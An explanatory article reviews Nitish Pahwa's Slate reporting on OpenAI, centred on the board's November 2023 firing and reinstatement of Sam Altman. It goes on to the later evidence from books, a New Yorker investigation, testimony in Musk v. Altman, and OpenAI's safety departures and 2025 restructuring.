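# Nitish Pahwa's Slate reporting on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the 2023 board crisis

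## Pahwa, Slate and the five days in which OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman

Nitish Pahwa covers business and technology for the online magazine Slate. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written repeatedly about its maker, OpenAI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The central event in that coverage is the November 2023 crisis. On Friday, November 17, the directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. After almost all the staff threatened to leave, the directors agreed to take him back by Wednesday, November 22. Insiders came to call those days "the Blip", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That article covers the trial in a lawsuit against Altman by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, where the events of those days were examined again.

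Pahwa describes himself on Bluesky as a staff writer covering business and tech. He was previously a copy editor at Slate, according to *Articles by Nitish Pahwa*, his author page at Grist, an environmental magazine that republished some of his work. Most of his articles from that period explain something odd, such as why the cryptocurrency industry wanted its own version of the Paris climate agreement. Another, listed on National Observer's *Nitish Pahwa*, explains why Toyota spent years treating electric cars as the enemy after pioneering greener ones. He also does original reporting, including work in 2025 on federal cuts to library and museum funding, but he more often explains and argues than reports leaks from inside a company. His first article on Altman's firing, which Slate published the same day, pulled together the facts then public.

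### A charity in charge of a company

Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* gives OpenAI's own definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's safety mission is to build such a system safely and for everyone's benefit.

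OpenAI's research needed a great deal of capital, but as a charity it had no shares to sell. In 2019, it therefore created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees became limited partners in the subsidiary, with a claim on its profits. OpenAI said at the time that it would cap each partner's earnings at a level negotiated in advance, and that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times the stake, an investor who put in $1 million could take out at most $10 million, however valuable the company became.

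The 2019 rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the subsidiary at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts. OpenAI put warnings about these arrangements in large purple boxes at the front of its paperwork for investors and employees. During the crisis, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* that OpenAI had told investors it was under no obligation ever to make a profit.

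Microsoft invested anyway, pledging $1 billion around the time of the 2019 restructuring and providing computing through Azure, its cloud service. By November 2023 it had pledged as much as $13 billion, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) put Microsoft's stake in the for-profit subsidiary at 49 percent. But Microsoft had no seat on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which sat above the subsidiary and had the power to hire and fire the chief executive.

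The board had unusually broad powers. Its members decided whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI, and a majority of them could add or remove directors. The Economist's *Non-profit motives*, published that month, described the board as "answerable only to itself". This structure was meant to let OpenAI resist investors who might prefer quick profits to safe AGI. One reason OpenAI later gave for changing it was that the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. The capped arrangement ended in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company now has ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors.

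Six people sat on the board on the morning of November 17, 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors with no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever sided with the three independents against Altman and Brockman. A majority required four votes, so the independents needed either Sutskever or Brockman to remove Altman. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the same four votes would have been one short of a majority.

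### From the firing to the return

On Thursday, November 16, Altman was on stage in San Francisco at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders. That evening, according to Brockman's later account, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. When Altman joined the video call on Friday, every director except Brockman was there, and Sutskever told him that he was out and that the news would be public very soon. Sutskever called Brockman at 12:23 p.m. to tell him he was losing his board seat but would keep his job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before. Mowshowitz timed the firing at 3:28 p.m. Eastern, or 12:28 p.m. in San Francisco, which fits the public announcement better than the call with Altman.

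In that announcement, published on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities, and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The directors gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated. They gave no other public reason at the time, and people still dispute what lay behind the accusation. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press the following morning, had little more than the board's phrase to explain the firing.

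The board named Murati interim chief executive and promised a formal search for a permanent one. It also said that Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company, reporting to the chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, resigned too. Microsoft's executives had reportedly learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), published that day, stressed Microsoft's long-term agreement with OpenAI and its commitment to "Mira and the team" but did not mention Altman.

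Over the weekend Altman's allies negotiated with the directors for his return, and on Sunday, November 19, he was back at OpenAI's headquarters. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati, who had held the post for about two days, with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Some reports date Shear's appointment to Monday, November 20, because that is when most people heard of it.

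The date of Microsoft's response varies for the same reason. Nadella announced late on Sunday night that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. His own page carries the date November 19, while Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023) reported the news on Monday. In the same message he wrote that he looked forward to getting to know Shear, so Microsoft was keeping its partnership with OpenAI while offering jobs to the people OpenAI had lost and to any employee who wanted to follow them. Several headlines described Microsoft as "hiring" Altman, but Nadella wrote that Altman and Brockman "will be joining", and on Monday he was still telling interviewers that he would back Altman at either company. Altman later wrote that he had decided on Sunday evening to go to Microsoft. He also thanked its executives for being ready to take everyone in "if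 we couldn't achieve our primary goal", which makes the Microsoft job sound like the fallback.

In their letter of Monday, November 20, employees told the board that its conduct had "made it clear you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded that the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduced passages in which they said that managers had worked "around the clock" for a settlement, and that the board had then replaced Murati against the company's interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing a copy of the letter obtained by the Associated Press, reported that they also alleged the board had said in a private conversation that allowing the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with the company's mission.

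Press accounts differ on the number of signatures, mostly because the total kept rising through the day. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505 out of 700. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that the total had passed 700 out of about 770 by Monday afternoon, and Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put it at 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern. The highest figure, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, comes from the Financial Times report in The Irish Times and describes the end of the day. A count of 745 also circulates. The Associated Press could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee, so the exact total is somewhat uncertain, but this hardly changes the overall picture.

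The letter's wording was also a little softer than the headlines. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and that they would act "imminently" if the board did not give way. Nobody can know how many would have left. But Microsoft had promised them jobs, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was publicly offering to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers, so they had less to lose by leaving than people who threaten to quit usually do.

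Sutskever was one of the signatories. Shortly before the letter came out, he had posted on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) covered his reversal that day. He did not say that he would leave the board. His reversal badly weakened the other directors' public position, but they kept their majority because, with Altman and Brockman gone, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the four remaining seats.

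Those three held out through Monday. A person close to the talks told the Financial Times they were prepared to test whether the staff would really quit. Meanwhile, investors in the for-profit subsidiary were exploring legal action, and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading an effort to bring Altman back. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to resign. Some of OpenAI's customers were approaching its rivals Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble continued. In a memo to staff late that night, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described "intense discussions" and said the two sides would speak again in the morning.

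They reached an agreement late on Tuesday, November 21. At 10:15 p.m., Microsoft updated its page with statements from Altman, who wrote that he was looking forward to returning, and from Nadella, who called the changes to the board a first step toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". If that was Pacific time, as seems likely for a company based near Seattle, it was already Wednesday on the East Coast and in Europe. The German broadcaster DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) therefore dated the news to November 22, now the usual date for his reinstatement. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* that Altman officially took up the post again on November 29. That day, Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff with the full terms.

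Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new initial board of three. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. The employees had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo was still a director at the end of the month, the only one of the six from November 17 who was.

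Murati became chief technology officer again, and the three researchers who had quit returned. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. Sutskever's future was less clear. Altman wrote that he bore him no ill will and that they were discussing how Sutskever might continue at OpenAI. Microsoft, which had no place on the board before the crisis, gained a non-voting observer. The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. On December 8 Taylor announced that he and Summers, who were overseeing the review, had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin of the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

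## How Pahwa explained ChatGPT's rise, Altman and the board crisis

On March 20, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Pahwa (2023) described in Slate the rush to add similar chatbots to other products. According to a summary on the website of Kore.ai, a business chatbot maker mentioned in the article, developers and startups were putting such bots into everything they could, often in ways that were "less scary than just plain weird". OpenAI had made this easier on March 1, when it began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. A small company could now offer a chatbot without training its own model. OpenAI charged by the amount of text the model processed, so its for-profit subsidiary had a direct interest in the craze. Someone could find the resulting products odd rather than frightening and still take OpenAI's safety mission seriously, since the mission mainly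 concerns systems far more capable than the chatbots of early 2023.

About three days after Slate's first report on the firing, whose headline ended "Here's What We Know", Pahwa published an article interpreting the events. Slate's newsletter gave its title as "Sam Altman's Firing Is Just the First Skirmish in a War Over A.I." According to Slate's summary, he found the saga a little stupid, but less so than it looked. Editors often write headlines and summaries, so the war metaphor may not be Pahwa's own. Still, the headline and summary both suggest that the article treated the firing as part of a serious, continuing conflict over AI.

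That Monday, Fortune (2023) wrote that the "48-hour OpenAI saga seemed to wrap" at around 3 a.m. Eastern with the news that Altman and Brockman were going to Microsoft, leaving many people with a lot of money at stake as big losers. Two days later, Altman had his old job back. The skirmish claim held up better because it did not depend on where Altman worked. If people disagreed about how to develop AI and who should control it, they would go on disagreeing whether he ran OpenAI or a research group at Microsoft. But this also makes the claim hard to disprove, since almost any later quarrel over AI could count as the next battle unless someone first specifies the sides and what they are fighting over.

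The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI*, published after Altman's reinstatement, included a quotation calling the crisis "an early skirmish in a war". The article described the crisis as at least partly a conflict between fear of AI's dangers and the attraction of its benefits and profits. It asked whether a few billionaire-owned corporations, a nonprofit consortium or the government would control the technology. It said Altman's return might show how much power capitalists and entrepreneurs would have over AI, at least in the United States.

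OpenAI's unusual structure was the best support for this kind of reading. The employees' letter alleged that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Directors of an ordinary company, who answer to shareholders, could hardly make that argument.

However, the board's public complaint was about candor, not safety. The people involved also didn't divide neatly into two camps, since Sutskever changed sides within days and Microsoft kept ties with both Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI's mission could clearly conflict with its business, but the directors might have fired Altman for another reason.

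## Competing explanations of the firing and the evidence that came later

Arguments over Altman's firing tend to mix the question of why the directors dismissed him with the question of why they had to take him back within days. Writers who disagreed about why he was dismissed sometimes agreed about why he returned. In 2023, explanations for the firing were mostly guesswork. Since then, former directors, former executives and Altman have given their accounts, several of them under oath.

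### Four explanations from 2023

On the night of the firing, Kara Swisher posted that, according to her sources, Altman's drive for profit and fast development had put him at odds with people on the nonprofit side who wanted more caution. According to Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, her sources saw OpenAI's November 6 developer conference, where Altman promoted consumer-style products, as the moment he went "too far, too fast". Those products included custom chatbots, a possible first step toward AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The chatbots' release reportedly infuriated Sutskever, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

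Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, took up the same idea for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She quoted Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who called the firing "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes". One group wanted to commercialize AI quickly, and the other feared it could threaten humanity's existence. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported this explanation. When employees asked Sutskever at a staff meeting whether the firing was a coup, he replied that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". His reply seems to fit the same explanation, but a director could say that about almost any reason for dismissing a chief executive.

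Pahwa's reading is closest to Hao and Warzel's. But they presented the firing as the end of a struggle inside one company, whereas Pahwa's headline called it the first skirmish in a larger war. His version therefore depends less on what the individual directors were thinking. It could still be right if they fired Altman for some other reason, though it would then explain little about the firing itself.

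The board said it could no longer trust Altman to be candid. Over the following weekend, two senior people at OpenAI said that safety was not the cause. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Neither man had taken part in the decision, and Shear's wording did not rule out a more general worry about safety. Their statements also made the grounds for the firing look trivial. If Altman had done nothing seriously wrong, a communication problem seemed a poor reason to endanger the whole company.

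Mike Solana, in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, an essay for his publication Pirate Wires, blamed the directors. He called them "decels", his term for people who want to slow technology down, and called effective altruism their cult. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize risks from AI. Solana pointed out that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement and to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. Toner had criticized OpenAI in print and praised Anthropic while on OpenAI's board. D'Angelo had created a product that competed with OpenAI's.

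These facts show possible motives, but not why any director voted as they did. Solana himself called D'Angelo "arguably sane" and wondered whether the others had talked Sutskever, the decisive vote, into firing Altman. The charge of incompetence is easier to support because it doesn't depend on what the directors believed. Platformer's column expressed sympathy for the directors' worries about AI but still concluded that the board had "botched its role badly".

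Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece, argued that the nonprofit never had the power it seemed to have. It said that financial interests prevailed when the directors made a decision that investors such as Khosla disliked, which showed that OpenAI was "entirely beholden to the forces of capitalism". It cited the new directors' business backgrounds and Microsoft's observer seat as proof. The piece mainly explains Altman's return, since it conceded that nobody really knew why the board had fired him, beyond a conflict between the nonprofit and for-profit sides.

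The article mentioned that staff had threatened to quit, but not that employees had a financial interest in the outcome. Investors valued the company at as much as $90 billion, so a collapse would have cost many employees a lot of money. This strengthens the structural explanation, since the people the board most needed to keep shared some of the investors' incentives. But they may also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at a decision nobody would explain to them.

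Some of these explanations can be true together, but they differ on what caused the firing. If the directors thought Altman was developing AI recklessly, they would have wanted to remove him even if he had told them everything, whereas caution on his part would not have changed their minds if they couldn't believe what he told them.

Commentators disagreed less about whether the board could have won. Platformer's column, written before Altman's return, argued that the directors could not have beaten him, however well they explained themselves. Solana, who despised the board, thought so too.

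### Staff complaints, a law firm's review and two books

In December 2023 The Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that fall with concerns about Altman. Employees accused him of being psychologically abusive and of creating pockets of chaos in the company. Readers could not check these anonymous accusations, but they came from inside OpenAI's management, which counts against the idea that a few outsiders with strange beliefs had taken over the board.

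In March 2024, OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the firing had followed a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. This supported the board's stated motive but did not fully endorse its decision. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of an inquiry into its own chief executive.

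More detailed allegations followed in 2025, when the Wall Street Journal published an extract from *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. According to the extract, Altman had said that OpenAI's legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, to skip a safety review, but the company's top lawyer had not said so. This allegation is more useful than a general complaint about Altman's character because someone could check it with the lawyer. Altman has since denied under oath that he is dishonest.

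That May, The Atlantic published an extract from another book, Hao's *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes the article, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Sutskever reportedly told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The directors had already found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. In 2023, Hao was one of the two reporters who described the firing as a clash of ideologies. In her later account, Sutskever still fears what AGI could do, but he is also judging Altman's fitness to control it.

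Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, went further and concluded that AI safety and effective altruism had not caused the firing. He thought the board had good reason to fire Altman for his conduct, especially for trying to force out a director he disliked by lying to directors about what others on the board had said. Most accounts identify that director as Toner. If they are right, her published criticism of OpenAI, which Solana treated as evidence against her, also set off some of the conduct that cost Altman the board's trust. Mowshowitz often criticizes Altman and worries a great deal about advanced AI, so he might have been expected to prefer the story in which the board acted to protect humanity. This gives his conclusion some extra weight.

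### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They spoke to more than 100 people, according to Mother Jones (2026), and drew on private memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the reporters describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

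Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, which quotes long passages from the investigation, Sutskever feared Altman enough to send them to the directors as disappearing messages. Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either man's papers. The alleged incidents were often small, such as offering two people the same job or telling contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream. Others concerned safety requirements.

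In one of these incidents, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, and McCauley learned of it only when an employee pulled her aside as she was leaving the meeting. The two leading explanations of the firing are hard to separate here, because the incident was a lapse in safety procedure, but the directors' complaint against Altman would have been that he had not told them about it.

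Altman disputed or said he could not remember many of the other stories:

| What the New Yorker's sources alleged | Altman's reply |
|---|---|
| When directors pressed him after the firing to admit a pattern of deception, he said, "I can't change my personality." | He did not recall saying it. |
| In 2019 he denied that a Microsoft contract contained a clause on mergers, until Amodei read it aloud. | He did not remember this. |
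| He accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of plotting a coup, then denied having said so. | He had accused them only of "political behavior". |
| He became chief executive through a secret deal to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. | He took the job only because others asked him to. All three men confirmed that an agreement existed. |
| Some directors who joined after his return never received a briefing on the WilmerHale findings. | He believed that they all had. |

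Several of these charges rest on memories of private conversations, and Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. But his complaints date from years before the firing, and he and Sutskever reached similar conclusions although they were not close then. An OpenAI board member, speaking anonymously, told the reporters that Altman badly wanted people to like him and cared almost nothing about the consequences of deceiving them. Sue Yoon, a former director, thought he was no "Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of whatever he was pitching at the time. If she is right, Altman could have misled the board repeatedly without thinking of himself as a liar.

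### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's credibility, though the suit was not about it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Musk owned a competing AI company, so the jury heard about the firing as part of a rival's case, although the main witnesses had been Altman's own colleagues and directors.

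On May 6 the court played Murati's recorded testimony. She said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), which also reported that she accused him of creating chaos. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* linked the remark about chaos to Musk instead. Both articles reported that she had questioned Altman's honesty.

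Toner's video testimony that week came closest to a direct answer from the board. She said the board's concerns began partly with Sutskever, who had confided in her, and that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors were worried about a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to their oversight.

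The next day jurors watched McCauley's deposition. She listed "buckets of concerns" that matched Toner's, and added complaints from senior leaders and "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behavior. She said honesty mattered especially at OpenAI because the nonprofit could resist investors only if management kept the board informed, and because she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise, according to Piedmont Exedra.

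Musk's lawyers returned that day to the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he had not investigated the facts he was asked to assume. His answer explains why a board might fire someone over such an incident, but it isn't evidence that the incident happened.

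In testimony on May 11, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, which is hard to reconcile with Swisher's early account, in which the developer conference of November 6 was the turning point. Sutskever also said that he changed sides and signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, but he did not say that he had stopped believing what was in his memo.

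Altman testified the following day. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he first answered "I believe so" and then changed it to yes, according to Quartz (2026). He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given little reason beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming. His description fits the board's public statement, but fits less well with the New Yorker's account of the call on which directors pressed him about a pattern of deception. That call, however, took place after they had fired him.

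On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims, finding that he had sued too late. The judge was not bound by their finding but accepted it. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk had wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit business and move up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit. His lead lawyer responded to the verdict with the word "Appeal", according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

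The verdict did not settle any questions about the firing. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted that the case ended before jurors could weigh its merits. Even if they had, they would have been deciding whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him.

### Which explanations held up

The later evidence strengthened the board's own explanation the most. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all said they could not rely on Altman's word, and Sutskever and Murati were senior executives with no obvious reason to want OpenAI to fail. Altman denies that he is dishonest, and nobody has proved every incident. But it is now very hard to argue that the directors invented their complaint about candor to hide another motive.

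The theory that a conflict between caution and speed triggered the firing became less convincing. None of the directors' published testimony describes a vote to slow research or stop a product. But safety was still relevant. Some of the most serious allegations concern safety reviews, and the directors were supposed to judge whether OpenAI was developing powerful AI responsibly. They could not do that if the chief executive gave them false or incomplete information. The safety mission therefore helps explain why they took Altman's alleged dishonesty so seriously.

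Later evidence weakened Solana's claim that a cult had captured the board, since much of the case against Altman came from executives. It better supported his low opinion of the board's competence. The directors had a long file of complaints and four votes, but they never gave employees an example. They also depended on Sutskever, who abandoned them within three days.

The directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, even after Sutskever's reversal, but they could not make employees stay. Altman ran his campaign from home, in what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Because Microsoft was offering everyone a job, the board could probably have kept control only of a much smaller OpenAI. Publishing its evidence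 might have changed some employees' minds, but nobody can say how many. The structural explanation of Altman's return has therefore held up well, especially once it includes the employees' financial interests.

A reporter in November 2023 could not have seen Sutskever's memo or heard about the safety review that Altman allegedly said GPT-4 Turbo could skip. The staff complaints did not reach the press until December. Altman's supporters were also saying far more than the directors, who said almost nothing. On November 30, CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) still described a "surprise coup" against a "widely admired" chief executive.

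But reporters had useful clues. The board had complained about Altman's candor, and both Lightcap and Shear had denied that a safety dispute was behind the firing. Altman's outside projects were also public, including a cryptocurrency venture, a new investment fund and a planned AI chip company. On the Monday after the firing, Platformer asked what he had told the board about them, and when. Reporters could not yet have answered that question, but they could have told readers that the directors' distrust of Altman was at least as plausible a cause as a fight over how fast to develop AI.

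## Safety and business at OpenAI since Altman's return

Pahwa's "first skirmish" claim is too broad to test against later events unless it is narrowed. The underlying issue at OpenAI in November 2023 was whether anyone could make the company put its safety mission ahead of its business when the two conflicted. Later fights over that issue, unlike ordinary trouble at a large company, support the claim.

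By 2026 Pahwa was writing about AI beyond OpenAI's boardroom, including AI advertising at the Super Bowl and the Pope's encyclical. Both were addressed to the general public, which had no part in the board crisis. These subjects fit the larger conflict in his 2023 headline and his interest in March of that year in the odd places where people were encountering chatbots. They suggest broader coverage more than a change of mind about OpenAI.

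Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertising inside chatbot conversations, weeks after OpenAI had said it would test ads in ChatGPT. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, called the game a "vivid snapshot" of the two companies' rivalry. Altman, who in 2024 had described advertising as a last resort, called the commercials dishonest. He said OpenAI would never run ads in the way they showed, and that advertising would let people who couldn't pay use ChatGPT. Both companies say they exist to make advanced AI safe, and they were competing over whose chatbot people could trust. But the dispute was about revenue, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to start it.

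### May 2024

OpenAI's first serious trouble after the crisis came in May 2024, when Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team with him, did the same a couple of days later. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) linked both departures to the months of speculation about Altman's firing.

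Sutskever's farewell gave little support to that connection, since he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Still, departing employees had a financial reason to be polite, because under OpenAI's usual exit terms at the time they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. When those terms became public, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and OpenAI dropped them.

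In 2023 OpenAI promised the superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then, but Fortune reported that it failed to deliver. This is stronger evidence than either man's parting words, because safety researchers and product teams need the same chips, and a shortfall shows what a company gives up when it has to choose. Altman replied to Leike that he was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

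By then OpenAI had broken up the team. At the end of the month it announced a new safety committee that Altman would help lead. Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that he would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the one he had just dismantled. The arrangement was obviously flawed, because the old directors had fired him for not telling them enough to oversee him. Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI turned it into a body of outside directors.

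The departures continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune in August that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was among those who left. He moved to Anthropic to concentrate on safety research, but said that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason. The number of departures therefore overstates how many people left in protest, although Leike and Kokotajlo clearly did.

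In May 2024, OpenAI also had a dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded "eerily similar" to her own. According to her statement, which Fortune reported, Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, and she had refused. He approached her again two days before OpenAI demonstrated its new model, and on the day of the demonstration he posted the single word "her". OpenAI stopped offering the voice after her lawyers asked how the company had made it.

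OpenAI said Sky's voice belonged to a different professional actress speaking naturally. Fortune quoted its statement that the voice was "not an imitation" of Johansson's. Later evidence favored the company's account. *What Scarlett Johansson vs. ChatGPT says about AI*, a Washington Post opinion piece very hostile to Altman, carried an update saying that the Post's own reporting backed OpenAI's story.

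The Johansson dispute resembled the board crisis because people again doubted Altman's account of his own conduct, though it did not involve safety, at least in the sense meant in OpenAI's charter. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* treated the voice dispute and the staff problems as signs that OpenAI had changed since his return. That comparison is difficult to test because OpenAI was also bigger by then, with more products and many more reporters covering it.

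### The end of the profit caps

The 2025 restructuring is the best evidence that the business side won. It removed the caps on investors' returns, above which all profits were to go to the nonprofit. If AGI turned out to be worth trillions of dollars, the nonprofit would have received most of that money under the old rules. Now shareholders would divide it in proportion to their holdings, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, started with about 26 percent, slightly less than Microsoft.

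OpenAI presented the change as a way to raise the money its mission required, and argued that the Foundation would grow richer as the company did. In *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely summed up the regulators' decision as permission to end the caps "with some strings attached". The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

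The nonprofit still has the legal power to do what its directors did in 2023, and its powers over safety are more explicit than they were. But the old board had legal power too, and it lost because the staff could leave together and Microsoft would hire them. The restructuring didn't change that. Employees now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their value, so they have even more to lose from a decision that puts safety ahead of growth. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control.

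A smaller change drew attention after OpenAI released the nonprofit's latest tax filing in November 2025. Earlier filings had given its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new filing dropped "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gave the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

However, OpenAI had used the shorter sentence in public for years, and it still describes its aim elsewhere as safe and beneficial AGI. One line on a tax form does not determine how engineers test a model. The removal of the words about financial return is probably the more revealing of the two deletions, because the filing became public only weeks after regulators let OpenAI remove the limits on its investors' returns.

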